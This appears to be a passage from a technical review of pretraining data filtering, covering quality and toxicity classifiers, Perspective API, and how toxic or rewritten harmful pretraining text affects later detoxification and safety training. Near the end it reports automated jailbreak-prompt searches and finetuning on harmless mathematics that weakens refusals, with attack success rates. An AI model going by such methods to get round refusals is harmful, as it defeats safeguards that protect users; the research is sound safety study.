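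This is the study's best evidence that a filter's scores can mislead a developer about the resulting model, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. All the book results come from a single dataset, NarrativeQA, and scores on it varied widely. In the experiments that removed one source at a time from the Pile, eight of the nine removals raised the NarrativeQA score, and even removing the books raised it by 1.0%. The most likely explanation is that the unfiltered Pile model happened to do badly on it. On C4, though, all four quality filters lowered the score, the strictest lowered it most, and the inverse filter raised it. A drop of 6.7% is probably real, but one of 2.2% could be noise.

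The biomedical and academic gains partly overlap, because three of the four biomedical datasets also count as academic. Those three consist of school science questions. The academic result fell from +6.4% to −0.3% when the filter removed another 7% of the corpus. Either that 7% was unusually valuable or these scores can vary by several points by chance.

The comparison also relies on two different datasets. The low scores for technical text come from the Pile, whose documents carry source labels, but the filtered models were trained on C4, and nobody knows how much technical text the filter removed from it. A page explaining photosynthesis to schoolchildren may look much more like Wikipedia than a journal article does. If so, the filter may have kept most of the pages that help with school science and removed advertisements and gibberish instead. The scores would then have described individual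 pages reasonably well, and the mistake would be using the average score of biomedical papers to predict how well the models answer biomedical questions.

Even an accurate quality score for each page would not have been enough to predict a filter's effect, because the value of a page depends on the task and on what else is in the corpus, and a single score includes neither. The quality filter at 0.9 and the inverse filter each removed 27% of C4. Removing the lowest-scoring 27% reduced performance on Wikipedia questions by only 0.3%, but removing the highest-scoring 27% reduced it by 5.0%. Performance on those questions seems to depend on whether the model has seen the highest-scoring text, and very little on how much low-scoring text it has also seen. On contrast sets, removing the lowest-scoring text improved performance by 6.8%, and removing the highest-scoring text reduced it by 6.4%.

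### Toxic generation rose in both directions

Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering increased toxic generation by between 7.3% and 11.1%, and that the inverse filter, which removes the highest-quality text, increased it by 9.7%. High-toxicity documents tend to have higher quality scores, so removing low-quality text leaves a more toxic mixture. That could explain the first increase but not the second, because removing the highest-quality text should then make the model less toxic. Longpre and colleagues concluded that a single measure of quality can't account for the result.

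Chance might account for much of the increase in toxicity. All five models in this comparison share one baseline, so if the unfiltered model happened to score low for toxicity, every filter would appear to increase it. This is a real possibility because the two sets of baseline scores differ. On prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.4% of the unfiltered model's continuations were toxic in the set used for the quality experiments, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, compared with 3.9% in the other set. Recalculating with the second set cuts the increases to roughly 3% to 6%.

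Even so, some increase remains on non-toxic prompts. In both sets, the unfiltered model had a toxicity probability of 41.8%, and the five filtered models had between 44.0% and 46.0%. The safest conclusion is that neither filter made the model less toxic. This matters because a developer might well assume that removing low-quality pages also removes the abusive ones.

Quality filtering also seems to have improved toxicity identification. A caption in the paper's appendix states the opposite, but the scores beneath it match the main text. The change again rose as the filter became stricter, from −0.1% at the mildest setting to 1.8% at the strictest, and this trend is stronger evidence of a real effect than the size of any single gain.

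### Perspective as filter and judge

Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team trained Perspective on forum comments that annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. Longpre and colleagues used it to filter whole web pages and books, and then to score what the models wrote. Using the same classifier to filter the data and score the models can exaggerate the improvement, as the human ratings in Welbl and colleagues' study had suggested.

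Two results suggest that the improvement was at least partly real. The blocklist removes documents without using Perspective, and it cut toxic generation by 25.6% on C4 and 28.0% on the Pile. This check is only partly independent, since obscene words also raise Perspective scores. Removing whole sources from the Pile, which involved no toxicity filter, produced the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Without books, toxic generation fell by 6.2% and identification by 1.3%. Without OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, they fell by 5.2% and 1.5%. Nobody rated the models' output by hand, so the true size of the improvement is uncertain.

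Perspective also makes it hard to compare studies. Welbl and colleagues reported that 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, but in this study a threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of C4. Part of the gap must come from the blocklist, which had already removed many toxic pages from the version Welbl and colleagues used. The unit of measurement probably explains some of the rest. In this study the blocklist removed 21% of C4, while counts from Dodge and colleagues show that it removed under 8% of documents. This difference would make sense if the 21% is a share of text and the removed documents are long.

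Changes to Perspective may also have contributed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon and colleagues, 2023) found that its scores had shifted substantially over time, because commercial services often get retrained. Researchers who tested the same models at different dates could therefore reach different conclusions. Longpre and colleagues cited this drift as a limitation of their own study, but they had run most of their filtering and testing within a short period, so comparisons within the study should be fairly safe. A threshold of 0.5 on Perspective may not mean the same thing in another study.

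Perspective API's toxicity scores will soon be impossible to check, because the service will end after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise the service's unversioned updates and the habit of using its scores as both the target of an evaluation and the standard for it.

### Small models, and strictness without accuracy

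Longpre and colleagues tested filtering only on small models, with 1.5 billion parameters. They did compare sizes when they tested the age of the corpus. A one-year gap between the pretraining data and the test lowered the scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter models by 0.41 points on average, but lowered those of models with 20 million parameters by only 0.08. The effects of filtering might also change with size, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A larger model may need fewer toxic examples to learn what toxicity looks like, which would weaken the trade-off, but it may also learn more from whatever toxic text the filter missed.

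Most of the tests also relied on finetuning, whereas people usually just prompt large models. Longpre and colleagues suspected that prompting would give similar results, but had not checked.

The study never measured how accurate its filters were, which is its most important limit for judging filters. Longpre and colleagues said they had no ground truth, and that "toxic" or "quality" meant only that a document had triggered one of the classifiers. They varied how strict each classifier was and observed what happened to the model, but they could not say what share of the removed pages a person would have called toxic.

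Lowering a threshold can only add to the documents removed, so recall cannot fall. Recall on toxic documents was therefore at least as high at 0.3 as at 0.95, whatever labels we choose. Across these thresholds, higher recall went with less toxic generation and worse identification of toxicity. Precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops, and without labels we cannot calculate F1 or know which threshold would have maximised it.

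For the quality filter, recall is harder even to define, since "quality" has no agreed meaning.

The study comes closest to varying accuracy when it compares Perspective with the blocklist, since Longpre and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective is far more accurate than rule-based methods. On C4, the more accurate classifier did seem to make a better filter. Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 removed 14% of the data and cut toxic generation by 23.8%, while the blocklist removed 21% for a similar cut of 25.6%. On the Pile, that advantage disappeared. The blocklist removed 29% of the data and cut toxic generation by 28.0%. Perspective removed 19% for a cut of 26.7% at a threshold of 0.5, and 40% for a cut of 31.1% at 0.3, so we would expect about the same result as the blocklist's from a threshold between the two. Perspective was also used to measure the toxicity of the models' output,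 which probably biases the comparison in its favour.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) later tested Perspective on labelled web pages and reported a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.63. These figures can't be applied to the 2023 experiments because the labels cover a broader range of harms than Perspective learned to detect and separate pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it. Still, they suggest that a developer who judged Perspective only by how well it classified documents might have rejected it for missing about half of the harmful pages, even though filtering with it had roughly halved toxic generation on C4, as measured by Perspective itself.

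## 2023 to 2026: whether a better quality classifier yields better training data

Longpre and colleagues had no labelled documents with which to measure their filters' accuracy. Other researchers have since measured both a classifier's performance and that of a model trained on the data it selected. The more accurate of two classifiers seems to select better training data when both learn from the same labels. But a higher score is a poor guide to the resulting model when the classifiers learn from different labels or the test measures some other skill.

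### Good image models are not always good filters

An early test of whether a better model makes a better filter used CLIP, a type of image model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. A CLIP model learns from pictures paired with captions and can score how well a caption matches a picture. Developers use one CLIP model to filter web data for training another by removing the pairs that score below a threshold.

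Fang, Jose and colleagues tested this in *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) using DataComp, a benchmark that fixes the training procedure so that only the data differ. They filtered the same pool of 128 million image-text pairs with CLIP models of varying accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and trained a new model on each selection. The filter's ImageNet accuracy was uncorrelated with the new model's. One filter did 30% worse on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP models but selected equally good training data.

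In a second experiment, they trained filters on 10 million image-caption pairs from a high-quality dataset, then gradually replaced those pairs with raw web data. The filter's own ImageNet accuracy declined mildly and steadily, but its usefulness as a filter fell sharply as soon as a small portion of raw data was added, and its selections were then only slightly better than unfiltered data. A developer who monitored only ImageNet accuracy would have missed that drop. One possible reason for it is that many captions in raw web data don't match their pictures. A filter trained on such pairs may learn to accept them while still recognising a dog or a bicycle.

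ImageNet accuracy, however, isn't strictly a document-level metric. It measures how well a model names objects, while a filter has to separate good pairs from bad ones, and the researchers had no labels for that task. Their result shows that a model's general ability is a poor proxy for its value as a filter. It doesn't show whether accuracy at the filtering task itself would have been a better proxy.

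Some ordinary improvements to the filter did help, though tuning a filter towards a test seems to help mainly with that test. Further training the filter on three curated datasets, including ImageNet's training set, raised the new model's ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%. The average over DataComp's 38 tests changed much less. It rose by one point in that comparison and fell by 0.3 in another. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) also used ImageNet's training set to build a filter, and reached 40.1% on ImageNet with the pool of 128 million pairs, compared with 37.1% for the best filter from Fang and colleagues.

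The filter's design also affected the results. Most text quality filters are binary classifiers that separate a reference set from raw web data. Fang and colleagues built two such filters for images, using the same high-quality captioned dataset as the reference. Models trained on the filtered data averaged 0.257 and 0.276 across the 38 tests, compared with 0.258 for no filter and 0.335 for a CLIP filter trained on the same captioned dataset. The binary filters measured only how closely an image resembled the reference images and did not check whether its caption was correct.

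### Human judgements of text

*DataComp-LM* compared several filters with human judgements of the quality of 499 documents, using ROC-AUC, the probability that a filter ranks a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one. AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a document is helpful, had the highest AUC, about 82%. The model trained on its selection scored about 28.5 on CORE, an average over standard language tests, while several fastText filters led to scores above 31. The fastText filters that led to the highest and lowest CORE scores both had an AUC of about 73%.

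With a sample of 499 documents, each AUC has a standard error of at least two points, so the human judgements couldn't have distinguished filters with similar AUCs. But the nine-point gap between AskLLM and the fastText filters is probably real, and the higher AUC went with worse training data.

What did change the model was the choice of reference set. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models, all with fastText filters.

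| Reference set | Share of documents kept | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus explanations from Reddit | 10% | 41.0 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 |
| Mix resembling GPT-3's reference texts | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 |

The Reddit explanations came from a forum where people ask for simple answers to difficult questions. A web page that resembles these answers may not seem better written than a Wikipedia article, but it probably has more in common with the tests, which are mostly questions. The stricter settings also did better here, unlike in Gao's work, though Gao used a different reference set and corpus.

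A more sophisticated classifier didn't help. In a comparison of 1-billion-parameter models, the CORE score was 27.2 when the training data was filtered with a classifier built on a neural network's representations of text, 30.2 with fastText, which mostly counts words and short phrases, and 27.5 with neither. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't explored run-to-run variation enough, so the 0.3-point difference between the first and last scores means little, but the three-point gap between the two classifiers is harder to attribute to chance.

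### Why the highest-scoring documents are not the most typical

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) showed that the usual explanation for why these filters work, that they find web pages similar to the reference set, is only partly right.

They used RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and several reference sets, including OpenOrca, which has instructions with model-written answers; KnowledgePile, which has knowledge-rich text; openwebmath, which has mathematical web pages; the mix from *DataComp-LM*; and questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science. For each reference set, they trained a simple classifier to separate it from the web corpus, kept the top-scoring share of the corpus, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on that share. They repeated this with shares of several sizes, all large enough to train on without repeating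 any text.

Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, although it dipped at the strictest settings with openwebmath, perhaps because the selected text was too specialised. The model's loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. It kept falling only when the reference set was ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus did.

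The reason lies in what the classifier's score measures. Let $p_{HQ}(x)$ be how common a document of type $x$ is in the high-quality reference set, and $p_{LQ}(x)$ how common it is in the lower-quality web corpus. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of documents from each gives the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{LQ}(x)}$$

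The score rises whenever the ratio $r$ rises, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by ratio. A document can score highly by being common in the reference set or by being rare on the web. For example, with invented numbers:

| Document | $p_{HQ}$ | $p_{LQ}$ | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.83 |

Document A is four times as typical of the reference set as document B, but the filter ranks B higher because B is ten times rarer on the web than A.

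We can also see why loss follows a U shape. Suppose the filter keeps every document with a ratio of at least $\tau$, and that these make up a share $k$ of the web corpus. In the filtered corpus, the density of a document type is then

$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x) = \begin{cases} p_{LQ}(x)/k & \text{if } r(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 3$ and $k = 10\%$, B becomes ten times as common, at 0.01, and A disappears. An ideal model's loss on a document is $-\ln p_{\text{filtered}}(x)$, so filtering lowers its loss on every type of document that survives by $\ln(1/k)$, or about 2.3 here. But the model isn't trained on the types that the filter removes, so it will predict them badly. A mild filter removes few of the types found in the reference set, so average loss on that set falls. A stricter filter removes more of them, and eventually the higher loss on those types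 outweighs the lower loss on the types that survive.

To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. Averaging the ten groups gave the U shape. The filter had selected web pages that resembled only part of the reference set, so in effect it had filtered that set too.

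Losing the rest of the reference set apparently did not lower test scores. Reference documents that look like ordinary web pages are probably worse on average, and the highest-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile was the most relevant to ARC-Easy. Further training on that tenth improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, while the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

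They describe the filter as giving more weight to reference documents that are far from the web corpus. Their formula shows that only the cutoff does this. Among the documents that survive, a type's share of the filtered corpus divided by its share of the reference set is proportional to $1/r$, so the types just above the cutoff gain the most.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether matching the reference set more closely gives better training data. They used importance sampling, which selects web pages so that their overall mix matches the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but lower accuracy on ARC-Easy. When the reference was ARC-Easy, the test itself, importance sampling did better on both measures.

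They also argued that filtered web text can be better than the reference set even when reference text is plentiful. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus and treated that selection as a new, very large reference set. A model trained directly on it had an accuracy of 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier on the new reference set and kept only the top 1% of the web corpus, and a model trained on that 1% had an accuracy of 53.8%. The second selection was much stricter, though, and strictness usually helped in their other experiments, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the second round of classification.

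### What a classifier can get right for the wrong reason

A classifier's accuracy depends on how well it separates the reference set from the web, and any difference between the two can help. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than those in RedPajama-V2, so the OpenOrca classifier learned to treat short documents as high quality. The bias persisted when Nait Saada and colleagues dropped the shorter OpenOrca texts, and disappeared only when they chose training documents from the web that were similar in length to the OpenOrca texts. This shortcut would raise the classifier's accuracy on held-out documents with the same difference in length, even though length has little to do with quality.

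They proposed a different test of quality. If one corpus is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean corpus should learn so efficiently that it predicts the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text itself. This is possible only because training is imperfect, as a perfectly trained model would always do best on its own kind of data. When they made text dirtier by shuffling the tokens in some documents, models trained on cleaner text mostly did have this advantage. Ranking text by the classifier's scores produced no such pattern. In one comparison, models trained on text with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5%, possibly because the middling text was more varied.

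These experiments show what a quality classifier measures, but they don't compare more and less accurate classifiers of the same kind. The models were small, and most of the accuracy results come from ARC-Easy alone. No reference set was best on every test, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that a quality filter can help with one kind of question and hurt with another.

### Classifiers for other languages

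Researchers building non-English corpora often report both a classifier's score and the results of a trained model. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) trained three fastText classifiers to recognise good Arabic text, each on a different mix of examples. On 52 human-labelled documents, half of them good, the classifiers' F1 scores were 14%, 50% and 91%. These differences are large enough for a useful experiment, but the researchers trained a model only on the best classifier's selection.

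They compared that model with one trained on the output of an educational classifier, which rates pages from 0 to 5 for their teaching value. The educational classifier had an average F1 of only 0.48, but its model did slightly better:

| Arabic filter | F1 | Average accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither classifier | n/a | 34.03% |
| Best fastText classifier | 0.91 | 34.29% |
| Educational classifier | 0.48 | 34.70% |

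This is weak evidence of a reversal. Choosing among six levels is much harder than choosing between two, so the F1 scores aren't comparable. Across three models trained on the educational classifier's data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.35 points, nearly as large as the 0.41-point difference between the two filters.

F1 can also be the wrong measure even when the labels match. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compared language models' ratings of documents, from 0 to 5, with people's ratings. Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT had one of the worst F1 scores, but its ratings had a high rank correlation with the human ones, so it put the documents in nearly the right order. A filter that keeps the top 10% uses only the order, so a judge that rates every document one point too high can have a very low F1 and still select the right documents.

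The Arabic results also show the base-rate effect. The best fastText classifier had an F1 of 92% on 50 documents from one method of extracting text from web pages, and 21% on 50 documents from a cruder method. The published figures imply that only three of the second 50 were good. The classifier found all three, but also accepted 22 bad ones. Another classifier accepted none of the three good documents and still had an accuracy of 94%.

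Rank correlation isn't a reliable guide either, at least when the trained models differ only slightly. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) scored French web pages with classifiers trained on other languages. They compared each classifier's ranking of the pages with a French classifier's, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the top-scoring pages.

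| Languages the classifier learned from | Rank correlation with the French classifier | Average accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | n/a | 39.5% |
| French | 1 | 40.9% |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 0.88 | 41.5% |
| Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan | 0.71 | 40.6% |

The Nordic classifier produced the best model, although it was not trained on any French. But changing only the random seed used to sample the classifier's training data shifted French accuracy by 0.8 points, so the three filters may be equally good. We can safely conclude only that a correlation of 0.71 was high enough to lose little or no accuracy. Turki and colleagues suggested that the Romance languages did worse because their grammar is misleadingly close to French. The Romance classifier also learned from a different set of good examples than the other two, which could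 explain its lower correlation just as well.

Training the classifier on harder examples seemed to produce better training data. Turki and colleagues used as bad examples pages that an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles, instead of random web pages, many of which are obvious junk. Pages in that range tend to be fluent but uninformative. The accuracy of models trained on the filtered data rose by 0.8 points in each of two French comparisons and by 0.3 points in Spanish. Each gain is small enough to be chance, but all three comparisons showed an improvement. A classifier trained this way would probably be less accurate on its own held-out examples than one that only had to recognise advertisements and broken menus, so a developer who chose between them by that accuracy might pick the worse filter.

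### Where a better classifier did select better data

In some results, a classifier's scores do track the value of the training data. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, trained a classifier on English examples and applied it to French text, using sentence representations shared across languages. Models trained on higher-scoring French text were more accurate, with a 6% difference between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring selections. Keeping the top 10% raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 50.4% on one French corpus and from 51.6% to 54.2% on another that already had extensive rule-based filtering. However, the study didn't report how accurately the classifier sorted labelled French documents, and the main tests were translated from English, which may have favoured an English idea of quality.

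The most direct evidence comes from *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection, the model's developer, had a language model label several hundred thousand web documents as good or bad, then trained two classifiers on the labels, one with fastText and one of its own design. It compared them with two public classifiers, including the fastText filter from *DataComp-LM*, on three document-level tests.

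| Test | *DataComp-LM* | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection, fastText | Reflection, own design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked difficult pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (rank correlation) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

Reflection then used each classifier to sort the same English web corpus into quality tiers, repeated the higher tiers on the same schedule, and trained models of increasing size. It reports that the models ranked in the same order as the classifiers. Matching the loss reached with Reflection's best classifier would have taken about 35% more compute with the *DataComp-LM* filter. Reflection treats differences below 5% as noise.

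The document-level comparison with the public classifiers isn't entirely fair, because the language model that labelled the ordinary web pages in the first test also supplied the training labels for Reflection's classifiers. Which public classifier is better also varies across the three tests. The comparison between Reflection's own two classifiers avoids both problems. Both learned from the same labels, and the one that reproduced them more accurately selected better training data. Their AUCs were ten points apart on ordinary pages, so this doesn't show that a gain of one or two points would matter.

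This agreement is also measured by loss on general web text. Nait Saada and colleagues had found that loss on a reference set and accuracy on a test can move in opposite directions, so lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. Reflection itself warns that agreement with human judgements may not predict how efficiently a model learns, and used the trained models as its main test.

However well a classifier ranks documents, the developer still has to decide how many to keep. Seto and colleagues found that the benefit of filtering levelled off when they discarded 95% of a French corpus, because the model had to repeat the remaining text. Turki and colleagues raised French accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1% by keeping 15% of the pages instead of 10%, a larger gain than any they got from changing the classifier. Reflection divided its corpus into twenty tiers and found that the smallest models in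 its experiments did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. It kept the top nine for its final model, which trained on far more text than any in the experiments, because it expected still broader coverage to help. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar trend with model size and training time but found no clear one.

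## 2025: what toxic text in pretraining does to later safety training

Most of the experiments so far tested a model straight after pretraining, when it is called a base model, or after finetuning it on the task in the test. Developers rarely release a base model without post-training, which usually includes finetuning on examples of good answers and training to refuse harmful requests. A base model that writes more toxic text than another may write less after both get the same post-training. A developer who compares filters by testing base models could therefore choose the wrong filter.

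Longpre and colleagues made a related argument in 2023, advising developers to protect a model's ability to recognise toxicity and to deal with toxic generation later. Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) tested the idea by adding toxic text to the pretraining data and then detoxifying the models. Models trained on some toxic text were more toxic than those trained without it before detoxification, but less toxic afterwards.

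### How rare concepts get crowded

The proposed explanation starts from how a language model represents concepts. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A developer can make the model less toxic by pushing its activations away from the toxic direction, which is called steering. But a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for, say, medicine, steering away from toxicity will also disturb what the model writes about medicine.

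Li and colleagues defined the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if $v_i$ is at right angles to all the other directions and 1 if it points the same way as one of them or exactly the opposite way.

They first studied entanglement in a tiny model with only four dimensions. Its training data came from three Markov chains, which are random processes where each symbol depends only on the one before. Each chain used the same four symbols, giving the model 12 features to represent. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the largest overlap can't be lower than

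$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11 \times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

In practice, average entanglement was about 0.8. When one chain supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the chain's share of the data grew. Li and colleagues suggested that toxicity in a filtered corpus is like the rare chain, so a model trained on that corpus has no clean direction to steer along.

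The test on a real language model used versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version was trained on the same 20 billion tokens of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two models trained at each share. Because the amount of C4 text stayed the same, a loss of clean text couldn't explain the results.

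The 4chan text had little effect on the models' general ability. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2% without it and 32.8% when it made up a fifth of the data. The models also became steadily better at recognising toxic text, as expected from Longpre and colleagues' results.

Li and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the activations of each attention head, one of the many small components in a model's layers, to tell toxic from harmless text in Toxigen. The probes' average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. The difference is small, but the model trained on 4chan also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, and steering acts on the heads whose probes are most accurate.

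However, entanglement was measured only in the tiny model. The language model's probes were tested for accuracy, and a probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with those of other concepts. Extending the tiny model's result to the language model is therefore partly an inference.

### Toxicity before and after detoxification

Li and colleagues tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful text. They also steered 30 attention heads at three strengths, finetuned the models on general instructions, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They then gave each model 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text to see how much each method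 damaged it.

The table compares models trained on C4 alone with models trained on 10% 4chan text.

| Method | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Instruction finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
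| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without detoxification, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic on both tests. With any of the methods, it was less toxic on both.

The steering results are less impressive than they look, because the same nominal strength did more damage to the model trained on 4chan. Strong steering raised that model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the other model. The theory predicts the opposite, since steering along a less entangled direction should do less damage. Perhaps the same setting pushes the 4chan model further.

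It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering had a loss of 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With lighter steering, the 4chan model had an advantage on both tests. With weak steering, it scored about the same on RealToxicityPrompts as the clean model did with medium steering, but its loss rose less and its Toxigen score was much lower. The large gap on Toxigen may have another cause, because the probes were trained on Toxigen text. If Li and colleagues used the same probes to steer, the steering would suit that test especially well.

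DPO provides stronger evidence. It needs no probe, and the two models ended with nearly the same loss. After DPO, the model pretrained with 4chan text scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.7 for the model pretrained without it. DPO is also closer to what developers do. Instruction finetuning showed the same pattern, but the gain was only about two points on each test.

Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose with larger shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, it was lowest at 10% on one test and 15% on the other. Li and colleagues said that developers would have to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

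An automated search for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests succeeded against both models roughly 80% of the time or more. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That difference could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

The toxicity scores all come from Perspective, and Welbl and colleagues had found that many of its high scores are false positives once a model has been detoxified. Low scores can also mislead. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity by 84%, and less coherent text may contain fewer insults only because it has less meaningful content of any kind.

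Li and colleagues added a concentrated source of abuse to a corpus that was already filtered. This is slightly different from testing whether developers should filter toxic text, the question to which they said their result was a "definitive answer". *Towards Safer Pretraining* used a prompted language model to label a million pages from each of three corpora, and classed 4.1% of Common Crawl and 2.1% of C4 as toxic. By that estimate, a developer who stopped filtering would add about two percentage points of toxic pages from across the web, rather than 10% from one forum. In the closest test, the model trained on the 5% mix also did better than the one trained on C4 alone, scoring 19.9 on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO, about ten points lower.

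### Removing harmful pages or rewriting them

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and also found that filtering alone could make a model less safe after post-training. But they got their best results by changing the harmful text instead of adding more of it.

They first had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then used the scores to train and test cheaper classifiers. Their final filter ran two classifiers, a prompted language model and a smaller model finetuned on the GPT-4o-mini scores, and took the higher of their two ratings. The table compares this pair with the single classifier that had the best F1 and with two existing tools.

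| Classifier | F1 across all six scores | Recall, pages scored 1 or more | Recall, pages scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | n/a | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | n/a | 10% | 26% |
| Best single classifier by F1 | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Final pair | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

A developer choosing by F1 would have rejected the pair. Maini and colleagues preferred it because their priority was to keep unsafe pages out of the "safe" data, and they accepted that it would flag more harmless pages. F1 is also strict here, since it counts a score of 2 instead of 1 as a mistake. All the figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, not with people.

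Some of the candidate classifiers made odd mistakes. One gave a page about motorised sunglasses a score of 4, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Another gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity". Neither was in the final pair.

Next, Maini and colleagues pretrained models on different versions of the data and gave them all similar post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. The rate was close to zero for every model immediately after this safety training, so testing only at that point would have shown no difference between the datasets.

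The differences appeared after further finetuning on school mathematics problems. Earlier research had shown that even finetuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics finetuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
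| Plus moral lessons based on those refusals | 20.0% |

A language model made the rewritten pages by turning harmful or sensitive text into lessons, podcasts and conversations that explained the subject with care. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. The refusals were dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. None of this had much effect on general ability. Average scores on standard tests ranged from 42.7% to 43.5%.

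Maini and colleagues concluded that the filtered model did worse because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. This can't be quite right, because the model refused almost every harmful request before the mathematics finetuning. Its refusals may instead have been less durable.

The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is also modest. If the tests contained 500 requests in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, even ignoring variation between training runs.

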